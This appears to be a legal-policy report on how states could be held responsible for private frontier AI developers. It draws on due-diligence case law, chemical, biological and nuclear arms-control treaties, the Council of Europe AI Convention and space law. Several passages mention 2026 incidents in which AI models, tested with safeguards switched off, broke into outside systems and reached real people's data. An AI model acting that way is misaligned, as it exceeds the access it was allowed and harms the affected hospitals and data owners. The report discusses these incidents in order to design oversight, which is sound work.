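A government has little idea what "reasonable care" requires of it until a court has ruled on its conduct. Judges can make the standard more precise by using technical norms. In *Pulp Mills*, they compared the mill's discharges with the joint river commission's limits, and in the climate opinion they accepted that even non-binding standards can help define due diligence.

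This is only a partial answer for AI, because developers write many of the existing safety standards themselves. A tribunal that relied on industry practice would require governments to ensure little more than what companies already do. There may also be no tribunal that can hear the case. Argentina could sue because the river treaty gave the ICJ jurisdiction, but neither the United States nor China accepts the court's jurisdiction over disputes in general.

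### Does it ask too little of weaker states?

The Commission expects more care from a state with a developed economy and strong institutions than from one without them, and the ICJ endorsed this in 2025. A developer might therefore move its riskiest work to a country with few inspectors. But the court also said that a poorer state must still use all the means it has, that its duties grow with its capacity, and that it cannot use a lack of resources to justify undue delay or a general exemption.

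The problem is fairly small for now, because the leading developers are based in the United States and China, which could hardly claim to be too weak to regulate them. It would become more serious if smaller states hosted the data centres for frontier training. But even a small state can refuse permission for a data centre or make the developer pay for outside inspectors.

### Can a claimant prove causation?

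A victim would struggle to show that better regulation would have prevented a particular intrusion. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that in *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia paid no compensation for failing to prevent the massacre because the evidence did not show that this failure had caused it.

The ICJ confirmed in the climate opinion that a state can be responsible without proof that its breach caused damage. Causation matters for reparation, and compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the damage. Portugal could therefore obtain a ruling that the United States had been careless, and perhaps a demand for better rules, without recovering the hospital's losses. The link would often be easier to prove than in climate cases, because an intrusion usually has one developer, one test and a set of logs, although the company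 would hold those logs.

### Does the duty cover digital damage?

The most serious difficulty for AI is probably that the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm apply only to activities that may cause harm through their "physical consequences". An attack that shut down a hospital's ventilators might qualify, but the theft of its patient records would not. The principle in *Corfu Channel* is broader because it protects the rights of other states and does not mention physical damage.

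Governments disagree about whether that principle binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but presented this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have since described due diligence as a legal duty in this field. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice to establish such a duty.

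Even supporters of the duty often define it narrowly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by international experts, recognises a duty of due diligence only for operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. The experts thought that a state that knows of such an operation must act to stop it, but they rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. On that view, the United States would have no duty to license or inspect hacking tests, and the loss of a few hundred rows of company data would probably not be serious enough to trigger the duty to act.

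The American position is hard to reconcile with the breadth of *Corfu Channel*, since it is not obvious why a state's duty should depend on whether the harm travels by sea or by cable. But customary law depends on what states accept, and the United States, the main home of frontier developers, does not accept this duty. Portugal could make a respectable argument but could not count on winning.

### Fixing the content of care in a treaty

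An AI treaty could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the steps each government must take. It could also state that the duties cover loss of data and disruption of computer systems, which would settle the dispute over digital damage for the states that join.

A licensing clause might require each party to ensure that nobody on its territory trains or tests a model above a stated level of capability without a permit. A claimant would then need to prove only that the permit was missing. According to the ICJ, preparing and communicating a national climate plan under the Paris Agreement is an obligation of result, while carrying it out is an obligation of conduct. An AI treaty could likewise make the permit compulsory and judge the government's later supervision by due diligence.

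A treaty could also oblige governments to require the pre-deployment testing that the Call for Control asked companies to accept, but the break-ins happened during tests of this kind. More testing without rules on test environments could lead to more accidents. The clause should therefore also cover test conditions, for instance by requiring that, before anyone switches off a model's safeguards, an independent party checks that the model cannot reach the internet.

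Under the general rule, a government may be better off not knowing what its companies are doing, although it can still be held responsible if it should have known. An incident-reporting clause would remove this advantage by requiring companies to report serious incidents within, say, 72 hours and governments to warn the affected states.

*Pulp Mills* partly supports this approach. Argentina could not prove pollution, but it did prove that Uruguay had failed to inform the river commission. It obtained only a declaration, and the mill stayed open. ESIL's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* notes that the court also did not hold that missing a procedural step necessarily breaches the duty to prevent harm. Parties that wanted a stronger remedy would have to write it into the treaty, for example by requiring a government to halt any test that lacks a permit.

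A government could cite its compliance with a detailed but weak AI treaty as evidence that it had taken enough care. The ICJ's view of the climate treaties could support this argument, because the court considered that a state which complies with them has probably met most of its customary duties as well. The parties to an AI treaty could reduce this risk by describing the listed steps as a minimum and letting a technical body update them.

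The climate opinion may also give a treaty some influence over states that refuse to join. The court put the burden on states outside the climate treaties to show that their policies satisfy customary law. If judges took the same approach to AI, the United States would have to show that its own measures were careful enough even if it stayed outside a treaty. The judges would first have to accept that the customary duty covers the harm in question, and the United States denies that it covers harm from cyber operations.

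## Arms control duties to ban, license and inspect private activity

Arms control treaties have required governments to regulate private companies for decades, and an AI treaty could use the same method. A state that gives up a weapon usually also promises to forbid it to everyone under its jurisdiction, since a ban on the army alone would leave a chemical company free to make nerve gas. Some treaties also require ordinary factories to submit reports and admit foreign inspectors.

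### The clause that extends a ban to companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), contains the fullest version of these duties. Under Article VII, each state must prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory, which includes companies, from doing anything the Convention forbids the state to do, and must make violations a crime. The state must also apply this criminal law to its nationals anywhere in the world, but that duty covers only natural persons. If an AI treaty copied Article VII, the United States would have to punish an American engineer who trained a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi, but not necessarily the American company that employed her there.

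Article VI allows companies to make toxic chemicals for industrial, medical and other peaceful purposes, but the state must ensure that nobody uses them for anything else and must open the relevant plants to international verification.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is much less detailed. Article IV, as reproduced by the University of Oregon, requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. It does not mention companies or criminal penalties, and it lets each government decide which measures are necessary. The United States ratified the convention in 1975 but did not pass a dedicated criminal law until 1990.

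Article 9 of the Mine Ban Convention (1997) expressly requires each member state to impose penal sanctions for prohibited activity by persons, or on territory, under its jurisdiction or control. An arms manufacturer in a member state therefore cannot make anti-personnel mines, even for export. But the Convention does not provide for routine factory inspections.

### Resolution 1540 and the Khan network

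These clauses bind only the states that join, and some states that join never pass the laws they require. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, exploited both gaps when he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private suppliers. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship bound for Libya with centrifuge parts from Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company. Scomi said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police found no offence. Malaysia belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but had no general law controlling exports of this kind.

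UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop any "non-State actor" from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which covers companies as well as terrorists. States must also secure related materials and control their export, transit and financing.

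The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including those that had refused to join the weapons treaties. Several governments objected that fifteen states should not legislate for the rest. In principle the Council could also require every state to license large AI training runs. But the United States and China both have a veto, and President Trump has rejected international control of AI. The Council would probably be useful only after the two countries had agreed on rules, which it could then extend to other states.

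### A chemical plant, from declaration to inspection

Suppose a private company in Texas makes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Phosgene is in Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that could help make weapons but that industry produces in large quantities for legitimate purposes.

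The plant made 20 tonnes last year and expects to make 250 tonnes next year. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare any site that makes, or expects to make, more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a calendar year. The company cannot avoid declaration by dividing production among buildings, because the threshold applies to the site's total. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide to the British declaration form, gives the example of three plants making 10, 5 and 6 tonnes, which together fall below the threshold.

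The company must report because federal regulations apply the treaty's requirements to "commercial entities and individuals", according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The company files with the Commerce Department, and the American government must send the declaration to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. A further declaration is due within 90 days of the year's end, stating what the plant actually made. The OPCW learns the owner, the address, the purpose of production and the amount within a broad range, here 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Other countries divide the work differently; India's statute, for example, created a national authority that also checks declarations for accuracy and completeness, according to Indian Kanoon.

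At 250 tonnes, the site also exceeds a separate 200-tonne limit, which opens it to inspection. OPCW software selects sites at random, giving some weight to geography and to what is known about each plant. The American government gets at least 120 hours' notice before the team arrives. The inspectors have no police powers, so if the company refuses to let them in, American officials have to ask a judge for a warrant.

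The inspection team has 24 hours on site unless both sides agree to extend the visit. It checks that the plant matches its declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. The inspectors may look at feed lines, control equipment, waste areas and the outside of the reaction vessel, and may take samples. They need the host state's agreement to see records, enter other parts of the site or send samples to an outside laboratory. If they found sarin at an American plant, the United States would have to answer to the OPCW, and the company would have to answer to American prosecutors.

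A visit is fairly unlikely in any given year. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025. Only 10 were at Schedule 3 facilities. Another 130 were at "other chemical production facilities", which make ordinary organic chemicals but might be able to make more dangerous ones. NACWC, India's national authority, gives the declaration thresholds for this group as 200 tonnes a year for a site, or 30 tonnes for a plant whose product contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The annex limits combined visits to these plants and Schedule 3 sites to eight a year for a country with 100 declared sites, and to 20 a year for any country.

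### The same steps for a frontier developer

The nearest equivalent of tonnage is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. President Biden used that figure in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A treaty could apply the chemical procedure roughly as follows, though the higher AI threshold is only an illustration.

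| Step | Chemical plant | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration threshold | 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year | 10²⁶ operations in one training run |
| Declaration | The company reports the site, product, purpose and approximate tonnage to its government, which informs the OPCW | The developer reports the planned run, data centres and safety tests to its government, which informs an international agency |
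| Inspection threshold | 200 tonnes | A higher figure, say 10²⁷ operations |
| Visit | Inspectors examine equipment and look for Schedule 1 chemicals | Inspectors count chips, check computing records and test the model |
| Violation | The state answers to the OPCW and prosecutes the company | The state answers to the other parties and prosecutes the developer or withdraws its licence |

The first difficulty is setting the threshold, because the same amount of compute produces a better model as methods improve, whereas a tonne of phosgene is as poisonous now as it was when the Convention entered into force in 1997. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it still covers only a few systems. This would spare smaller developers, but a model just below the new threshold could be more dangerous than any the old threshold was meant to catch. The treaty would therefore need a technical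 body that could lower the threshold as well as raise it.

On-site inspection is even harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can detect a nerve agent by testing a sample, but a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Governments also have no agreed list of forbidden models comparable to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A phosgene producer can show inspectors what it makes without revealing its process, whereas anyone who copied a model's weights would have most of the product.

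Splitting up work to stay under a limit is also a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals. Two chemical sites making 25 tonnes each don't have to be declared, because the limit applies to each site. Several data centres, however, can cooperate on one training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small facilities. A compute limit should therefore apply to the whole run, wherever the chips are.

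A rule that covered only training runs would also not have applied to the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests, so the developer would have to declare its hacking tests too.

One advantage with AI is that few companies are involved. Belfield estimates that international rules could focus on five to ten of the largest, so inspectors could visit all of them every year instead of choosing some at random.

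### Nuclear safeguards at private facilities

The nuclear system is a closer model for continuous monitoring. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever owns it. In Japan, private utilities such as Kansai Electric keep accounts of the fuel at their reactors and report to the government, which reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors check the accounts, verify the fuel and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to notice in time if anyone diverts about eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

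A similar system could keep accounts of AI chips. Inspectors would record where each chip was and check that it stayed there. But a chip can switch from legitimate to forbidden work without moving, so inspectors would also have to account for how it was used.

The more serious weakness of the precedent is political, because the treaty does not require safeguards in the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. Both have voluntarily accepted some inspections at civilian sites. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require a private American operator to cooperate if the IAEA selects its facility, but the US government can exclude sites for national-security reasons. An AI treaty with the same division would place the strictest duties on countries with few frontier developers and make inspections voluntary in the countries with the most.

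### How well states have carried out these duties

Most parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have passed laws to implement it, though some have taken a long time. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties had reported implementing legislation by July 2025. In 130 of them, the legislation covered all the basic measures, including penalties and crimes committed abroad. The other 27 parties had no law or had not reported one. A year earlier, 164 parties had reported legislation, which covered all the basic measures in 128 of them, and 29 had not reported any (OPCW, 2024). If two more parties a year continued to report legislation, the last would do so in about 2039, more than 40 years after the Convention entered into force.

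The record may be somewhat worse than it looks, because governments report on themselves. Only 136 replied to the 2025 request for updates, including nine of the 27 without a reported law, and the OPCW generally left the status of those that did not reply unchanged. The figures also do not cover whether police and prosecutors enforce the laws.

Declarations are often late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports that 72 states met the 31 March 2026 deadline for declaring their 2025 activities. For 2024, 76 states filed on time and 101 had filed by March 2026. Belgium was a day late and Kuwait almost a year. A delay of almost a year may be tolerable for an established chemical plant, but an AI developer could train a model, release it and start on its successor before anyone read the declaration.

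Inspections have been more consistent. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, reports 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states up to August 2025. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its director-general warned in March that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

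Under the Convention's strongest power, any party can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. No state has ever used this power, perhaps because governments are reluctant to make such a public accusation or to risk one in return. An AI treaty would therefore do better to rely on routine visits than on challenge inspections.

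The record on Resolution 1540 is harder to judge. When the Security Council committee that monitors it completed its 2022 review, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted at least a first report. A report may describe strong export controls or only an intention to draft them, so the number measures participation more than compliance.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body like the OPCW. A private laboratory may face strict national rules, but no international body checks its work or the government's supervision of it. Some members exchange information about relevant facilities each year, but many do not. The Soviet Union joined the Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which was nominally a civilian organisation.

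Between 1995 and 2001 the members negotiated a protocol that provided for declarations and visits to facilities, including private ones. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. The concern about cheats was reasonable, since the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon and a laboratory can destroy a culture quickly. But without the protocol, governments have little except intelligence and trust to rely on when judging whether others comply.

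Members of the Convention's working group still disagreed over verification and financing in August 2026, according to a news report listed in CBW Events' *Documents published in August 2026* (2026).

As in biology, the same AI work can be useful or dangerous, and software is easy to copy or delete. But frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a fermenter. An agreement on large training runs could probably support inspections, while one on what people do with small models might end up closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection regime.

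### Bond v. United States and the limits of domestic law

Even if a state passes the required law, its courts may read it narrowly. *Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned Carol Anne Bond, who put toxic chemicals on a friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob after learning that the friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The act had copied the treaty's very broad definition of a chemical weapon.

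All nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond. Six held that the act did not cover a purely local crime because Congress had not clearly said so. The other three would have ruled on constitutional grounds. The majority left in place *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which lets Congress pass laws to implement a valid treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power.

The decision is a fairly small obstacle to licensing frontier developers, because they sell their products nationwide and Congress could rely on its ordinary power over interstate commerce. It matters more for a treaty that bans all harmful hacking with AI, since a court might not apply the federal statute implementing it to a student who uses a chatbot to get into a former partner's email. Congress would do better to write the compute threshold and the forbidden activities into the statute than to copy a broad treaty definition.

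Congress can also limit a treaty deliberately. The 1998 act lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If an AI statute had the same exception, the government could use it to keep inspectors out of any lab that works with the military or intelligence agencies, even though the refusal could still put the United States in breach of the treaty.

### Proposals for AI agreements

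Belfield's proposal follows the chemical and nuclear pattern quite closely. Each state would require developers to give notice of frontier training runs, protect their models from theft, report on large data centres and submit models for testing. Over time, the notice requirement could become a requirement for prior approval. An international agency would check the national systems, and states without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

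The chip restriction would give a strong incentive to join to a country that wants to host data centres and has no other supply of chips. It would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and whose government controls their export. China would have a reason to join, but also a reason to keep building its own chips. The plan therefore depends on American support at the start.

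Inspectors would have to check much more than a developer's buildings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish two tasks: checking that a company's declared computing work is what it says it is, and making sure that it has no undeclared work or hidden data centres. The first could require access to the developer's models, data and code, and the second a count of all its large groups of chips.

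Counting chips is the least intrusive part of inspection. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, recording the chips and installing cameras. To find out what the chips were doing, inspectors would need a record of each job and might have to repeat parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted. To test the finished model, they would have to confirm that the company had given them the model it was actually using.

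Baker and colleagues propose devices that would check these records without revealing the company's secrets, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them. Interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers could start sooner. Both would depend on domestic law, because an employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement and could face dismissal or prosecution for talking to a foreign inspector. The statute implementing the treaty would have to override such agreements when employees report to inspectors.

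A national regulator with good legal powers could manage with less access than this, because a private company, unlike a state, cannot easily build a secret data centre or block a court order. But a home state might help its own developer to cheat, in which case other governments could not rely on its regulator. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the system to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would at least keep inspectors away from ordinary businesses and researchers.

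Companies would also try to influence when the limits ended. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute that states would relax once certain conditions were met. Developers would have a financial reason to satisfy the wording of a condition, such as a required safety result, even if the danger remained. A fixed expiry date would be easier to verify, but developers that expected the cap to lapse could spend the final months preparing for much larger runs. Finke prefers a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. That organisation would need its own expertise, since the companies know the most about the technology and would gain the most from an early end to the limits.

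## How the Council of Europe's AI treaty deals with companies

States have already agreed on one treaty specifically about AI, but it gives governments much more freedom in how they treat companies than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature on 5 September 2024, but the treaty is not yet in force. The organisation has 46 member states, is separate from the European Union, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its AI treaty does not require licences, set compute thresholds or provide for international inspections.

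### Public work and private work

Article 3(1) divides AI activities into two groups. Under subparagraph (a), each party must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". If a welfare office hires a company to assess disability claims with a model, the Convention covers the company's work on those claims. The Council of Europe (2024) confirms in its explanatory report that subparagraph (a) includes work under public contracts.

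Subparagraph (b) deals with everything else companies do. A party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose. It can do so by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

The choice matters because Chapters II to VI contain most of the treaty's substance. They require measures on transparency, accountability, discrimination, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system may significantly affect must be able to complain to an authority. Governments must also have a system for managing risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate".

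According to the treaty's explanatory report, a government must do more than acknowledge the risks from private companies, but it does not necessarily have to pass laws. Voluntary measures may be enough. A state could therefore meet its binding duty under the treaty through a voluntary code of conduct for companies.

### Three declarations and one developer

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists three declarations on how parties will deal with private actors. The EU will apply Chapters II to VI to them through its AI Act. Norway will also apply those chapters to them, but does not name a law. Ukraine will instead take other appropriate measures. The other 18 signatories can make their declarations when they ratify.

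Suppose an American developer sells a tool that ranks job applicants in Paris, Oslo and Kyiv, and the Convention is in force for France, Norway and Ukraine.

In Paris, the developer would have to follow the AI Act, which covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. The Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use, so the developer must manage the tool's risks, document how it works and design it for human oversight. Separate duties apply to the general-purpose model behind the tool. If the model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk under the Act, the developer must also evaluate it and report serious incidents.

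Under the Convention, a rejected applicant in Oslo should get enough information to contest the decision and have somewhere to complain. But the Convention puts these duties on Norway, so the developer's obligations would depend on Norwegian law. Existing rules on discrimination and data protection might cover some of these duties, and Norway could adopt the AI Act's rules to cover the rest.

In Kyiv, the developer might have no new legal duties, because Ukraine's measures could be voluntary, though it would have to report on them within two years of becoming a party. That would change if a Ukrainian ministry used the tool to hire civil servants, because subparagraph (a) would then apply.

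The EU's declaration also limits its promise to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It does not mention companies that train a model in the EU but neither sell nor use it there, although the Convention deals with the whole life of an AI system, including development.

### Security work and tests

Under Article 3(2), a party does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The explanatory report states that this exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers companies. Article 3(4) separately excludes national defence.

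When a developer takes a contract with a tax office, its work therefore moves from the loose duty in (b) to the full Convention under (a), but the same work for an intelligence agency can fall outside the Convention altogether. The small cryptography team that the NSA reportedly asked American labs to set up would probably be exempt, even if the agency directed it closely.

The national security exemption applies to activities, not products, so a model that analyses intelligence for a ministry is still covered by the treaty when an insurer uses it to set premiums. Other governments may struggle to verify which use is which, especially if the developer trains a single model for both. They may not even be able to discuss the problem with the EU. When the member states' ministers approved ratification in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), they told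 the European Commission not to discuss national security uses at meetings of the Convention's parties.

Article 3(3) also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This would normally exempt a hacking test on a sealed network, but arguably not one that can reach real people's data, as several did in 2026. Even if the United States were a party, however, subparagraph (b) would only require it to address the risk, perhaps through voluntary guidelines for test contractors.

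### How the negotiators reached the compromise

Since 2020, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had wanted a treaty that covered companies. It argued that voluntary company policies were not an adequate substitute for law. In a 2021 consultation with more than 200 participants, respondents disagreed on whether to regulate the private sector directly, and some thought self-regulation could replace binding rules.

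The main negotiations began in spring 2023. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) finds, partly from interviews, that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. The Biden administration wanted a treaty on governments' use of AI. Congress was still debating whether to regulate companies, and American officials did not want to make international commitments that they had no domestic law to carry out. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American request for flexibility on the private sector.

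The Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide membership than about a demanding text. They could accept a less demanding treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless. Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch wanted independent oversight and explicit bans on some uses of AI.

The treaty's drafting group met confidentially, and the published papers from the plenary sessions do not reveal the states' positions (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Observers from companies and civil society could attend the plenaries but not the drafting group. In a report to the Parliamentary Assembly, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complains that the drafting group settled the treaty's scope at the very last stage and left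 the plenary no time for a meaningful debate.

The Assembly approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024 but regretted the unequal treatment of public and private actors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. Ævarsdóttir's report had called the difference a "significant loophole". It also proposed limiting the security exemption to activities "necessary" for national security or defence, and deleting the separate exclusion for defence. The governments kept both exemptions when they adopted the Convention a month later.

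### Was it a good bargain?

The case for the compromise is that a stricter treaty would probably have had fewer members. A government without an AI law can join this treaty, start with modest measures and strengthen its declaration later. The drafters wrote in the explanatory report that they expected this. The United States signed on the first day, and might well not have if the treaty had required Congress to regulate AI companies.

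The loophole is also smaller for the Council of Europe's own members. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, they must already protect people from some abuses by private companies, and subparagraph (b) does not let them reduce these duties. Stoyanova argues that the AI treaty's principles could guide how human rights law develops. Someone harmed by a company's AI system in Kyiv might therefore have a claim against Ukraine in the European Court of Human Rights, regardless of Ukraine's declaration. The United States and Japan are not subject to that court.

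The argument against the treaty's approach to companies is that it requires little of countries without AI laws, where it could add the most. The EU already regulates companies under the AI Act, so its commitment under the treaty changes little. A country with no such law can promise "other appropriate measures" and carry on much as before. If it does too little, the other parties can raise the matter at their conference, but for disputes, Article 29 provides only for negotiation or another peaceful method that both sides accept.

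Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions will probably make the Convention less effective but that its flexibility makes it more adaptable and easier to join. The negotiators weakened the private-sector clause largely to accommodate the United States, which has signed the treaty but has no obligations under it, and whose current president rejects international control of AI. The compromise therefore looks poor so far. It may still prove useful, because a later administration could ratify the treaty without new legislation on private companies.

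### Signatures and ratifications

The Convention had 21 signatories by its second anniversary, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The EU was the first to ratify it, on 15 May 2026, and Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June. The Treaty Database showed no further signatures or ratifications by 23 October.

Under Article 30, the Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it counts only towards the five. Its 27 members belong to the Council of Europe, but the decision approving ratification states that only the Union should become a party. The three must therefore come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four more signatories, including three of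 those 15, had ratified by the end of December 2026, the Convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

If the EU does not get the 27 votes it wants in the conference of the parties, the Commission should propose that the member states join the treaty alongside the Union.

The Swiss government plans to bring the Convention into national law and aims to have a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026, according to Burkhalter's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that on 28 October the government reviewed the work so far, which combines binding measures with guidelines and voluntary commitments. Burkhalter describes the Convention as applying primarily to state actors, so Switzerland may well end up closer to Ukraine's choice than to Norway's.

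### No duty aimed at general-purpose models

The Convention defines an AI system broadly enough to include both chatbots and fraud detectors, but it has no separate category for the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Eight of them had negotiated or signed the Convention, and the researchers found that this gave them no duty aimed at general-purpose models.

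Only 22 per cent of the provisions found in the twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule requiring developers to have their models evaluated. The EU's rule comes from the AI Act, which it adopted before signing the Convention.

The data end in July 2026, so they cannot show how governments will behave once the Convention is in force. Japan, for instance, could meet subparagraph (b) by requiring developers to evaluate their models. But it could also choose a much weaker measure, and the Convention gives it little reason to prefer the stricter one.

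### When the domestic law changes

The EU has decided to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. This gives the treaty real force against companies, but changes to the AI Act also change the treaty's effect.

Such a change took effect about ten weeks after ratification. The Digital Omnibus on AI is a set of amendments the Commission proposed to simplify the implementation of the AI Act, according to its title in the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The developer of the recruitment tool would have had to comply from 2 August 2026 but now has until 2 December 2027. The EU could make this change without amending its declaration or asking any other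 signatory.

The delay did not breach the Convention, because the Convention was not in force. If the EU made a similar change after it took effect, the EU would still have to meet all its obligations to the other parties under Chapters II to VI, because a party cannot use its internal law to justify breaching a treaty. But those chapters require "adequate" transparency and "appropriate" measures, and another party would struggle to prove that a postponement fell below such a standard. A breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention would be much easier to prove. If Congress raised the declaration threshold for phosgene from 30 tonnes to 100, the United States would clearly be in breach as soon as it failed to declare a 50-tonne site.

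One advantage of relying on domestic law is that legislators can respond to new dangers faster than treaty parties, who must all accept any amendment to the Convention. For example, the Digital Omnibus banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

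A treaty on frontier AI could keep some of this flexibility by setting a few minimum duties and leaving the details to domestic law. It could require parties to notify one another before they weaken an implementing law. It could also let a party move from "other appropriate measures" to applying the treaty fully to companies, but not back again. Some governments would be less willing to commit to full application if they could never reverse it, so the parties might instead allow them to move back after a notice period of, say, two years.

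## Space law and the supervision of private operators

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires a state to authorise what companies do in space and supervise them afterwards, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention lets a government deal with private companies through voluntary measures. On the usual reading, Article VI also makes the state responsible for the companies' conduct as if it were its own. The United States and China are both parties, so the main home states of frontier AI developers already accept this rule for the space industry. Commercial providers now account for 70 per cent of launches, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), and in 2025 a rocket took off every 28 hours.

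### The text, sentence by sentence

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. States are also responsible for "assuring" that these activities conform to the treaty. Article IV forbids weapons tests on the Moon, for example, so a government must make sure that no national activity, public or private, includes one.

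The second sentence of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers only private operators, whose activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A government therefore has to approve a company's satellite in advance and still supervise it ten years later, when it is running out of fuel and the operator has to move it out of the way.

The final sentence of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers international organisations that operate in space. It makes both the organisation and those of its members that have joined the treaty responsible for compliance. A similar clause in an AI treaty would stop governments from avoiding responsibility by running a lab jointly.

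The treaty does not define "national activities". *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) describes three views. Some scholars think the phrase means the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. Others attribute an activity to the states that launch the object, procure the launch or provide the launch site. A third group includes any activity under a state's jurisdiction, whether that jurisdiction is based on the company's nationality, the territory it operates from or the state's registration of the spacecraft.

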